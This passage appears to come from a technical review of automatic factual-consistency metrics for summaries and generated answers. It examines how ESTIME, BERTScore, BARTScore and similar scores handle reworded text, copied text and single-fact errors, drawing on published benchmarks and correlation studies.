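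*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that, in the models it covers, many of the most similar raw embeddings belong to variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", while related words with different spellings tend to be less similar. If the same holds for ESTIME-soft's model, the score would be much higher when an output changes "bridge" to "bridges" than when it changes "opened" to "inaugurated".

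Contextual embeddings, which BERTScore uses, also have difficulty with synonyms. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Garcia that closely resembles the choice between Outputs B and C. It used sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "we're going to the airport by coach" and the same sentence with "bus" or "bicycle". If BERT represented synonyms well, "coach" should be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle", but this was true in fewer than half of the cases. A method with one fixed vector per word succeeded in more than half. BERT may have done worse because it relied heavily on the surrounding context, which was identical in all three sentences.

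This result supports ESTIME-soft's choice to remove context before comparing the two words. But it doesn't show that BERT's raw embeddings would do better, because Garcia's fixed vectors came from a different method. Some evidence also favors BERT. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) found that BERT ranked synonyms as nearest neighbors much more often than ELMo, an earlier contextual model, and ranked words of the same category less often, though opposites also ranked as similar.

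Language models may well contain the information that these cosines miss. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) note that opposites such as "happy" and "sad" appear very similar because they share contexts. Yet a simple classifier they trained on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 correctly identified up to 98% of the opposites and 74% of the synonyms in their test. Synonyms were the hardest relation to recognize in all three models they studied.

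Another remedy is to change the vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues took lists of synonyms and opposites, pulled the synonyms' vectors together, and pushed the opposites' vectors apart until their cosine was 0 or below. A third term kept the rest of the vectors close to their original arrangement. This raised the correlation of GloVe with SimLex-999 from 0.41 to 0.58. For a restaurant booking system, they also treated every pair of competing values, such as Chinese and Indian food, as opposites.

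ESTIME-soft could treat city names the same way. If "Derby" and "Leeds" had a cosine of 0, Output B would score 8/9, or 0.889, below Output C's 0.944. Vasilyev and Bohannon used only BERT's unmodified raw embeddings, so it is unknown whether this would help on real summaries.

### Other effects of new words

Five more problems follow from the formulas or from how the matching works. Vasilyev and Bohannon's two papers don't measure how often any of them occurs.

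The most extreme case is an output made only of new words. "A Derby councillor inaugurated two tunnels yesterday" has no word in common with the example source, which supports none of it. ESTIME then has no tokens to check (ignoring the full stop), so it raises zero alarms, the best possible score. A summary that passed every check would get the same score. Reporting the share of tokens that ESTIME checked would show the difference.

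ESTIME-soft has the opposite problem. A new token can never match itself, so it always costs something, even when it is accurate. If $q$ is the share of new tokens in the output and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between their raw embeddings and those of their matches, the score can't exceed

$$S_{\max} = 1 - q\,(1-\bar c).$$

Suppose 35% of the tokens in an accurate summary are new and $\bar c$ is 0.55. The summary can then score at most about 0.84. Output A, which names the wrong mayor but uses only source words, scored about 0.956, so it would pass any threshold low enough for the accurate summary to pass. When outputs differ a lot in how much they reword the source, the score may mostly reflect that difference.

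Vasilyev and Bohannon point out that new words also affect the checks on the words around them. When the program hides "opened" in Output B, the remaining text contains "Derby", which appears in neither source sentence, so the match must rely on "bridge" and "Monday". One new word nearby probably does little harm, but several could lead to a wrong match. Flagging "opened" for this reason would correctly mark Output B as wrong, but not because of its actual error. The same kind of disturbance in Output C would cause a false alarm.

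Rewording can also cause false alarms on words that do come from the source. In the accurate sentence "Friday saw the York market shut", hiding "Friday" leaves a gap at the start, just before a verb. In the source, "Friday" comes at the end of a sentence, after "on", so the most similar gap could easily be the one left by hiding "mayor" or "The". ESTIME would then raise an alarm on "Friday", and the sentence would score worse than Output B. Such false alarms may have contributed to ESTIME's weak result on human-written summaries with generated errors.

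Finally, the tokenizer may split a rare name into pieces, some of which might occur in the source. Suppose an output mentions "the mayor of Yorkham" and the tokenizer splits the name into "york" and "##ham". ESTIME would check "york" because the source contains it, probably match it with "leeds", and raise an alarm. It would catch this invented city only because the name begins with "York", whereas it would not check "Derby". If all of a name's pieces occur in the source, one error could raise several alarms. The number of alarms can therefore depend on how the tokenizer splits a name, regardless of how serious the error is.

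### How many new words do summarizers use?

These problems would matter little if new words were rare. Vasilyev and Bohannon built ESTIME on the assumption that summarizers add very few, and wrote in their follow-up that current systems "rarely introduce words not from the text".

That was true of some systems at the time. Durmus and colleagues measured the share of new words in summaries from several systems, each trained on one of two news datasets. The share was between 0.6% and 5.2% for systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles, and between 29% and 34% for systems trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

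The difference came mostly from the training data. One summarizer with a built-in copying mechanism used 0.6% new words after training on CNN/DailyMail and 30% after training on XSum. The assumption held for summarizers trained on CNN/DailyMail, a popular dataset, but was already wrong for others in 2020.

Lyu and Ke (2025) provide more recent figures in *Not too long do read*. They collected 35,626 pairs of scientific abstracts and very short summaries, mostly from biology and medicine. Researchers had written the summaries for annotated bibliographies. Five open-weight language models then summarized the same abstracts, except for five abstracts used as examples in the prompt.

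| Writer | New words | New word pairs | Average length in words | BERTScore against the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 74% | 60 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 3 | 35% | 77% | 29 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 | 38% | 81% | 153 | 0.869 |
| gpt-oss | 39% | 81% | 62 | 0.875 |
| Llama 4 | 40% | 82% | 43 | 0.857 |
| Researchers | 46% | 86% | 25 | 0.841 |

At least a third of the words in the models' summaries did not appear in the abstracts. ESTIME would leave roughly that share of each summary unchecked, or somewhat less if pieces of the new words occur in the abstract.

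The figures probably overstate how much new content the models added. Many of the new words near the beginning of the summaries were standard in scientific writing, such as "study" and "demonstrates". The abstracts also averaged only 192 words, so they contained few words to reuse. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticizes this measure because it ignores the length of the source. A 20-word summary with 50% new words gets the same value whether its source has 100 words or 10,000. The share of new words may therefore be lower for long articles. But the XSum systems summarized full news articles and still used about 30% new words, so short sources can't be the only explanation.

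The share of new words in a summary also depends partly on how the user runs the model. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that makes a Llama model copy more from news articles. With this method, the model produced fewer new word sequences, and its summaries scored higher on faithfulness in both human ratings and automatic metrics. Someone who wants to rely on ESTIME could therefore have the model copy more. Lyu and Ke instead showed their models five summaries written by people, which may have encouraged rewording. All five of their models date from 2025, and none is proprietary.

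The BERTScores in the last column of the table are a reason to be cautious about similarity-only scores. Across the six rows, BERTScore tends to fall as the share of new words rises (Spearman's $\rho$ = −0.77). The researchers' own summaries scored lowest against the abstracts, and DeepSeek-R1, which used the fewest new words, scored highest.

The researchers' low score may have other causes. They may have drawn on the full papers, so the abstracts might not support everything they wrote. Their summaries were also the shortest, which would lower BERTScore if Lyu and Ke used F1, since a short text covers less of the abstract. The scores therefore do not show that experts describe papers less accurately than language models do.

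### Do the scores still agree with human judgement?

Durmus and colleagues also tested how well automatic metrics agree with people on summaries with few new words and on summaries with many. They left out every summary sentence that was an exact copy or substring of a source sentence, because such sentences are almost always accurate. Five annotators first judged whether each remaining sentence made sense. The researchers then sampled 200 meaningful sentences for each combination of system and dataset and had annotators compare each one with its article.

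Sentences with more new wording were generally less accurate. Depending on the system, annotators judged sentences faithful 64% to 95% of the time for CNN/DailyMail and 39% to 61% of the time for XSum. Contradictions were more common on CNN/DailyMail, and information absent from the source was more common on XSum. Added information is especially troublesome for ESTIME because expressing it often requires new words.

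But new wording is an unreliable sign of error. In the sentences sampled on CNN/DailyMail, 13% of three-word sequences from the system with the copying mechanism were new, compared with 39% from a newer system based on BERT. Yet annotators judged the copying system's sentences faithful only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the BERT-based system. A score that mainly penalizes new wording would wrongly rank the copying system higher.

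The next table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of each metric with the human judgements. All the metrics compare the summary sentence with the article.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail (few new words) | XSum (many new words) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entailment model | 0.03 | −0.06 |
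| FEQA | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The word-overlap metrics had a weak correlation on CNN/DailyMail and none on XSum. BERTScore stayed at about 0.10, which suggests that embeddings help when the output uses different words. But the XSum result is based on only 286 sentences, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.10 would also be too weak to identify individual errors.

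BERTScore did poorly even on CNN/DailyMail, although its correlation with consistency on SummEval was about 0.34. The two studies differ in several ways, including the systems and the use of single sentences instead of whole summaries. But leaving out copied sentences probably explains part of the drop, because much of BERTScore's agreement on SummEval could come from recognizing copied text.

FEQA, the method Durmus and colleagues propose, did best on both datasets. Like Q², it generates questions from the output and answers them from the source. The expected answer to each question is a name or noun phrase in the summary sentence. For Output B, the question might be "The mayor of which city opened the bridge on Monday?", and the answer from the source would be "Leeds", which doesn't match "Derby" in the output. For Output C, the question might be who inaugurated the bridge, and a good question-answering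 model would find the answer even though the source uses "opened".

FEQA only partly avoids the problem of new words, because it compares the two answers by the words they share. In a manual check of 100 questions, a correct answer lost credit in 16% of the cases for different wording, such as "Donald Trump" for "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

The entailment model's poor result is less informative today, because Durmus and colleagues used a 2017 model, and the larger models that Honovich and colleagues tested did much better. BERTScore's weak result on XSum, however, is consistent with its chance-level AUC on BBC summaries in Honovich and colleagues' later comparison.

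### What happens when only the wording changes?

We can test the effect of new words more directly by rewriting an output without changing its meaning and checking whether the score changes. Comparing two datasets can't isolate this effect, because the systems, articles and errors also differ. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used the rewriting test on 711 summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it or replacing common words with synonyms.

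They tested six metrics: SummaC-Conv and SummaC-ZS, which use entailment models; AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck, which are models trained to evaluate text; and BARTScore, which estimates how probable the summary is given the source. They did not test BERTScore or ESTIME. For each summary sentence, the program retrieved the most similar source passages, scored the sentence against each, and kept the best score.

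The largest shifts were on the 351 legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

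Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by about a quarter and SummaC-Conv by about a third. Replacing words with synonyms cut BARTScore by more than half. MiniCheck and UniEval hardly moved under synonyms, and paraphrasing even raised UniEval slightly. On the other two sets of summaries, paraphrasing changed every average by 0.04 or less, so the large drops may be specific to legal language. (Averages can hide larger changes in single summaries, because increases and decreases cancel out.)

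The last column shows the reverse effect, with five of the six averages rising after an irrelevant sentence was copied from the source into the summary. The source fully supports a copied sentence, so a high score for it is correct. But the increase suggests that these metrics score copied sentences higher than the sentences of the original summaries, which people wrote in their own words.

This test depends on the rewrites keeping the meaning of the original summary. Mujahid and colleagues checked them with an entailment model, which flagged 0.4% to 2.3% of the paraphrased sentences and 1.3% to 3.4% of the sentences with synonyms as contradicting the original. These rates are low enough to trust the results in the table.

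A third kind of rewrite is much less reliable. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, but the entailment model flagged 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences. Mujahid and colleagues say this is expected because negations spread across a summary may look like contradictions when a program checks one sentence at a time. But one of their examples changes the claim that certain models learn from observations into the claim that they don't. MiniCheck's average on the legal summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.40 under this rewrite, and at least part of that drop may have been correct because the meaning had changed.

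The same test would be informative for token-matching scores. BERTScore and ESTIME-soft would probably drop when words are replaced with synonyms or paraphrases, since nearly every replaced word lowers the similarity of a pair. ESTIME's response is harder to predict. Synonyms that don't occur in the source would not be checked, which could reduce the number of alarms, but changes to the surrounding text could add false alarms. A stable count might mean only that these two effects canceled out, so the test would also need to record how many tokens ESTIME checked before and after each rewrite.

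## Can shared words hide a change of meaning?

An output can be wrong even when every word in it appears in the source. One such output is "The mayor of York opened the bridge on Monday. The mayor of Leeds closed the market on Friday." It has exactly the same words as the example source, but the source supports neither claim. Any count of shared words would give it a perfect score, and BERTScore would put it close to 1, for the same reason that it barely penalized Output A. ESTIME should raise an alarm on each city if its context matching works.

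### Do embeddings follow the words or the meaning?

Rizwan and colleagues measured how often a language model's vectors reflect shared words more than shared meaning. They used triplets, each with an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." Its paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and its distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

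For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, scaled the average to length 1, and measured the distance $d_\ell$ between each two sentences. (For vectors of length 1, a smaller distance always means a larger cosine.) A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $a$, $p$ and $x$ for the anchor, paraphrase and distractor, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of triplets, the success rate is

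$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,x)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\left[d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,x),\, d_\ell(p,x)\}\right].$$

If the three distances fell in random order, the rate would be one third.

They tested two families of general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, which are trained explicitly to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The triplets came from CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts, and SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions.

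The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but they may not have needed to compare meanings. A typical anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". Only the paraphrase shares the anchor's name, so a model can succeed just by comparing names. On SugarCrepe++, the same models did well when the distractor changed the main object of the caption, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as "open" pizza boxes to "closed" ones, or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is inside or outside a building. The general-purpose models also failed often on these captions, even in their upper layers. Training for similarity of meaning evidently reduces the influence of shared words without removing it.

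One might expect this influence to be weakest in the layers where a token's vector holds the least information about the token itself. Rizwan and colleagues located these layers with their probes for recovering tokens from vectors. Each probe is a linear map from a token's vector $h$ to the space of the raw embeddings:

$$z = W h + b.$$

The probe guesses the token whose raw embedding has the highest cosine with $z$. It was least accurate around the middle of the model, at about 40% to 60% of the depth. The success rate on the triplets was also low there, as were the results on several standard tests of meaning, including classification and retrieval. The vectors in this region had lost much of the token's identity without gaining a clear representation of meaning. A layer that keeps little information about the exact words is therefore not necessarily a good layer for comparing meanings.

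In another test, closer to token matching, the researchers trained probes to identify which of 1,000 common senses a word is used in. In two versions of Gemma, accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but it was no higher in the late layers than in the early ones.

BERTScore's recommended layer (17 of 24) and ESTIME's layer 21 both lie above the dip, so the dip is probably not the main problem for either score. This comparison is loose because the models differ and because the triplet test compares whole-sentence averages, which token-matching scores never compute.

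### BERTScore on sentence pairs

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tested BERTScore itself, though with references instead of sources. They used linear regression to explain the score of a sentence pair by four kinds of similarity:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{meaning} + \beta\,\text{syntax} + \gamma\,\text{shared words} + \delta\,\text{word forms} + \varepsilon.$$

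Human ratings measured meaning, and a word count that ignores order measured shared words. All variables were on a common scale, so their coefficients can be compared.

For BERTScore, the coefficient of shared words was 0.61 on translations and 0.67 on a set of simple sentence pairs, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 for meaning. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, showed the opposite pattern, with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.19 for shared words and 0.48 and 0.62 for meaning. Unlike word counts, human ratings contain noise, so some of the effect of meaning may appear in the coefficient of shared words. But this can't explain the difference between the two metrics, because the regression used the same ratings for both.

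Kaster and colleagues then used BERTScore and similar metrics to compare an original sentence with two others: a paraphrase that shared few of its words, and a copy with its nouns shuffled, so that "on lobster dive in California" became "on dive lobster in California". Across 1,452 such cases, the metrics clearly favored the shuffled sentences. Some of the shuffled sentences are more garbled than false, and a reader could still guess what the lobster sentence means, so the result partly reflects tolerance of bad grammar.

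A second set of 100 cases had fluent distractors, such as a sentence about Quintiq buying Dassault Systèmes rewritten so that Dassault Systèmes buys Quintiq. The metrics slightly favoured the paraphrase, although BERTScore favoured the distractor more than metrics based on whole-sentence vectors did. But the paraphrases in this set shared almost as many words with the original as the distractors did (0.84 compared with 0.94, against 0.49 and 0.99 in the first set). BERTScore's preference for the distractor therefore seems to depend on how many more words the distractor shares with the original than the paraphrase does.

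### A distractor that outscores the summary

Rizwan and colleagues extended their distractor test to summaries. For each of 500 BBC articles from XSum, they had GPT-5.2-mini write a distractor that reused the article's names and phrases but conveyed nothing of its topic, events or conclusions. They then compared each distractor with the human-written summary.

BERTScore gave the distractor at least as high a score as the real summary in 64% of cases. Distractors averaged 0.691 and real summaries 0.649. BARTScore made this error in only 20% of cases. Its averages, −3.918 for distractors and −2.945 for real summaries, are log-probabilities per token, so a typical token of a real summary was about 2.6 times as probable as one of a distractor.

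The candidates were most likely scored against the article, which makes this a test of source-based BERTScore. The paper calls the metrics reference-based, and its appendix defines BERTScore as a comparison with a reference summary. But XSum has only one human-written summary per article, and that summary would score 1 against itself, not 0.649.

The 64% reflects both XSum's heavy rewording of its articles, which lowers the summaries' scores, and the distractors' reuse of the article's words, which raises theirs. Many XSum summaries also contain details that the article doesn't support, so some of them should score lower, though hardly below a text about something else. The figure shows that a text can score high without saying anything the article says. It doesn't estimate how often BERTScore goes wrong in use, because no ordinary summarizer would write such distractors.

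ESTIME, which Rizwan and colleagues did not include, would probably do better on these distractors because it hides each word before matching. A familiar word in an unfamiliar context should then often match a source position that holds a different word.

### What do the matched tokens have in common?

BERTScore sums over pairs of tokens, so its matches can be checked. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, asked how many of these pairs connect phrases that express the same information. For the reference "Federer beat Nadal yesterday", the sentence "Nadal lost to Federer" expresses some of the same information. "Federer and Nadal's match was close" shares only the topic, but BERTScore can still match both names.

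They used news summaries from two evaluation campaigns in which experts had marked every phrase with the units of information it expresses. Let $A$ be the set of matched pairs, $A_{\text{same}}$ the pairs whose tokens belong to phrases with a common unit, and $W$ the sum of the similarities in a set. The share of the score that comes from shared information is

$$\frac{W(A_{\text{same}})}{W(A)}.$$

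In the 2008 data, this share averaged 15% for BERTScore and 25% for ROUGE, which counts shared words. For BERTScore, it was below 25% in 83% of summaries and never above 50%.

In a grammatical breakdown of the same matches, those between noun phrases made up 46% of BERTScore, and those between common function words such as "the" made up 32%. Complete matches of a verb with its subject and object, the closest equivalent of "the mayor of Leeds opened the bridge", made up 0.1%.

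These numbers come from comparisons with references, and they would probably be better for comparisons with sources. BERTScore matches every token to another, even when no true counterpart exists. An accurate summary that selects different content from its reference must therefore have many matches without shared information. A source contains a true counterpart for every claim in a consistent output, but BERTScore's formula can still match a token to a different mention of the same word.

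Deutsch and Roth also found that comparing ROUGE with human ratings may not reveal this weakness. They computed ROUGE from noun phrases alone, which mostly reflect the topic. The score's correlation with ratings of how well each summary met the request for information fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 for individual summaries, and from 0.80 to 0.79 for whole systems.

### Changing one fact at a time

The most direct test of source-based BERTScore changes one fact in a summary and keeps nearly all the wording. The benchmark *BUMP* contains 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. Crowd workers made the smallest edit that would introduce one error into a human-written summary from CNN/DailyMail. They were told what kind of error to make for 693 pairs and chose freely for the other 196. *BUMP* computes BERTScore precision against the source article.

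One edit shows that an error can consist entirely of material from the source. The article values a drug seizure at over \$105 million and elsewhere mentions nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The edited summary gives the value as "more than \$250 million", although the 250 in the article is a weight.

The benchmark reports two results for each metric. The first is how often the edited summary scores lower than its own original, where guessing would give 50%. The second is the AUC when all originals and edited summaries are pooled. These are the results for the 693 pairs:

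| Metric | Edited version scores lower | Errors using source material | Errors adding new material | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 92% | 92% | 93% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 84% | 85% | 88% | 0.72 |
| BERTScore precision | 81% | 77% | 86% | 0.55 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 68% | 70% | 74% | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 67% | 57% | 78% | 0.53 |

BERTScore ranked the two versions correctly in about four out of five pairs. It did worse when the error reused the article's content, but it still ranked 77% of those pairs correctly, compared with 57% for ROUGE-2. BERTScore must therefore measure something beyond the number of shared words.

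Yet its AUC was barely above chance. A single error lowers the score in the right direction, but by too little to stand out from the differences between summaries. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the error shifts the average by $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.18\,\sigma$, less than a fifth of the normal spread. BERTScore may thus help to choose between two nearly identical drafts of a summary, but it can't tell a user whether a single summary contains an error of this kind.

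Some of the benchmark's original summaries already contained errors, which lowers the AUC but has little effect on the comparison within pairs. BARTScore may also have had an advantage because its model had been trained to write CNN/DailyMail summaries.

### How copying distorts comparisons with human ratings

BERTScore agrees fairly well with human ratings on SummEval, but an AUC of 0.55 suggests that much of this agreement doesn't come from detecting errors. Most likely, BERTScore gives higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, and copied text rarely misstates it.

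Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) formally define this problem in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. A property such as copying is a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric relies on that property if, on the test set, the metric still correlates with the property but no longer agrees with the ratings.

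On SummEval, two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with density, the average length of the copied passages, than with human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings. DAE, an entailment model that checks the grammatical links between words, had correlations of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings. Density alone correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did.

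The weakness became clearer when they ranked whole systems. They compared all pairs of systems, then only pairs of "abstractive faithful" systems, which copied relatively little (density below 30) and had an average consistency rating above 4.5. The table shows how often each measure ordered a pair the same way as the human raters.

| Measure | All pairs | Abstractive faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
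| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model | 78% | 28% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Among the abstractive faithful systems, the first four measures did worse than chance. Human ratings of these systems are so close together that part of the human ranking is probably noise. But noise would only push the results towards 50%, so these measures appear to track a property that runs opposite to the human ranking in this group.

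The last row shows an attempt by Durmus and colleagues to fix this. They gave the model a second task, predicting density from its internal representation, and reversed the training signal from that task, so that the model learned to predict consistency from a representation with less information about density. Its correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy in the difficult group was more than twice that of the same model without the second task. Trained metrics evidently need not rely on copying.

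They did not test BERTScore, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. A partial correlation measures how strongly a metric $F$ agrees with human ratings $H$ once copying $S$ has been taken into account:

$$r_{FH\cdot S} = \frac{r_{FH} - r_{FS}\,r_{SH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FS}^2)(1-r_{SH}^2)}}.$$

If density's correlation with the ratings was also 0.38, controlling for density lowers DAE's correlation from 0.38 to about 0.15. Son and colleagues reported that source-based BERTScore had a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings and just over 0.6 with copying, while copying had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings. If these figures are comparable, controlling for copying lowers BERTScore's correlation with the ratings to about 0.2. Some ability to detect inconsistency remains, but much less than the original figure suggests.

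### When is copying good evidence?

A defender of these scores could reply that "spurious" is too harsh. Copying a complete sentence is one of the surest ways to avoid misstating the source, so lexical overlap is real evidence of consistency. On this view, a partial correlation controlling for overlap also removes some of what a good score should measure.

The best support for this reply comes from *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*. Six clinicians checked 245 sentences that a language model had written about hospital stays of patients with HIV. The share of copied words alone correlated with the sentences' error rates at 0.457 (ignoring the sign), almost as strongly as BERTScore precision at 0.482. Averaging that share with an entailment model's score raised the score's correlation from 0.453 to 0.524, so overlap added information that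 the entailment score lacked. The same averaging raised BARTScore's correlation only from 0.539 to 0.542, presumably because BARTScore already reflected the amount of copying.

In the same study, clinicians distinguished between facts that weren't in the notes, facts that the summary got wrong, and misleading omissions. The share of copied words had a correlation of 0.39 with the first kind of error, 0.25 with the second and 0.02 with the third. This pattern makes sense because an invented fact usually requires new words, while a wrong combination of real facts doesn't. One summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, though the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. Matching the summary to its source can't detect that kind of error, since the copied words match perfectly.

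As the researchers narrowed the test to the sentences with the fewest copied words, the correlation between copying and the error rate also fell, and it fell faster than that of any version of BARTScore they compared. In the quarter of sentences with the least copying, versions of BARTScore trained on medical text reached correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the standard version, although the standard version had correlated better on the full set.

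The reply therefore holds when outputs vary widely in how much they copy and their errors mostly add new material. It fails when all the outputs copy to a similar degree, because overlap then can't distinguish them. Even where it holds, a user could count copied words instead, which takes far less computation than embeddings, so the score is only worth computing if it detects something the count misses.

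### Tests that control for overlap

One way to check this is to group outputs by overlap and evaluate a metric separately in each group. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller fact-checking models this way, sorting claims into five bins by the share of their two-word sequences that occur in the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, the models caught unsupported claims with high overlap only about half the time. They also wrongly rejected many supported claims with low overlap. Reliance on shared words is therefore not limited to token-matching scores.

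*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from a range of surface features, including word overlap, then sorted summaries by the classifier's confidence. Every metric did best on the summaries where the classifier was confident, and older metrics such as SummaC-Conv did much worse on the others. Those other summaries may also be harder for people to judge, so noisier labels could explain part of the decline.

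For token-matching scores, a small experiment could separate the two influences by crossing support with overlap. The example outputs, together with a copy of the first source sentence, fill its four cells:

| | Only source words | One new word |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | copy of the first sentence | Output C ("inaugurated") |
| Unsupported | Output A ("York") | Output B ("Derby") |

Within each column, the overlap is the same, so a count of shared words can't tell the supported output from the unsupported one. The count also wrongly ranks Output A above Output C. ESTIME separates the two outputs in the left column but not in the right, because it checks only words that appear in the source and so skips both "inaugurated" and "Derby". A full version of this test would need hundreds of sources and should report the columns separately, so that success in one doesn't hide failure in the other.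 *BUMP* comes close to the left column because its errors are made from source material, but it has no accurate rewordings like Output C, so it can't be used to test whether a score ranks them above a fluent error built from the source's own words.

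## Do these scores catch errors made by current language models?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns models from 2023 such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports the most negative result. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves documents and a language model answers a question from them. The retrieved documents are the source, and the answer is the output.

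Sinha combined three scores, all meant to be higher for wrong answers. One is the cosine distance between the embedding of the whole answer and that of the closest source sentence. Another is 1 minus the probability, from an entailment model, that the source entails the answer. The third works token by token. With $K$ for the content tokens of the answer, it is the share of them whose best match in the source has a similarity below 0.3:

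$$T = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\mathbb{I}\left[\max_{\alpha}\,\mathrm{sim}(t_i,t'_\alpha) < 0.3\right].$$

This is a similarity-only score that counts poor matches instead of averaging all of them.

Sinha set the thresholds using a technique called conformal prediction. One collects answers known to be wrong and picks the threshold that about 95% of them exceed. If new errors come from the same distribution, the detector will catch about 95% of those too. The method doesn't limit how many faithful answers the detector flags.

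| Data | Origin of the errors | Score | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped in from other documents | all three combined | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | all three combined | 50% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | all three combined | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | all three combined | 100% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | token score alone | 98% |

Flagging 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the errors, but it would also flag 95% of the faithful answers. The token score was no better than random flagging on HaluEval, and the combination was only slightly better on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 faithful answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 95%. Sinha concludes that embeddings have a fundamental limit, because they can't be used to distinguish errors by models trained on human feedback from faithful text.

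### How much depends on the 95% target?

To catch 95% of 600 known errors, the threshold must be set at the 30th lowest score among them, so it depends on the errors that are hardest to detect. A detector that works well on the other errors can then flag too many faithful answers to be useful. On HaluEval, the entailment score had an AUC of 0.81, but it flagged every faithful answer at the threshold needed to catch 95% of the errors.

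Sinha's own figures show what a looser threshold would have done. Let $s$ be the entailment probability of an answer, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a group of answers. Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2,$$

and the share of answers with $s \ge 0.5$ can differ from $\mu$ by at most twice this amount. The wrong answers had a mean of 0.415 and a standard deviation of 0.461, so between 52% and 65% of them scored below 0.5. The faithful answers had a mean of 0.933 and a standard deviation of 0.201, so only 2% to 11% of them did.

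Sinha compares the embedding scores with a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the source and the answer and replied "faithful" or "hallucination". It flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the errors, which is close to what the entailment model would have achieved with a threshold of 0.5. The judge looks far better mainly because Sinha required only the other scores to catch 95% of the errors. The judge's one-word verdict has no threshold to lower, so it is unknown how many faithful answers it would have to flag to catch that many.

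Sinha posted a revision of the paper on 18 December 2025, a day after the original, and no third version had appeared by February 2026. The revision makes the comparison harder to interpret because it puts the judge's 7% in a column for 95% coverage, omits the 67%, and gives the judge an F1 of 0.91. A detector that catches only 67% of the errors can't have an F1 above about 0.80, so the two versions contradict each other. The revision also defines higher scores as more suspicious but then flags the answers at or below the threshold. Sinha's code presumably uses a different rule, since this one would have flagged nearly every faithful answer in the swapped-answer test.

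### Errors made to order

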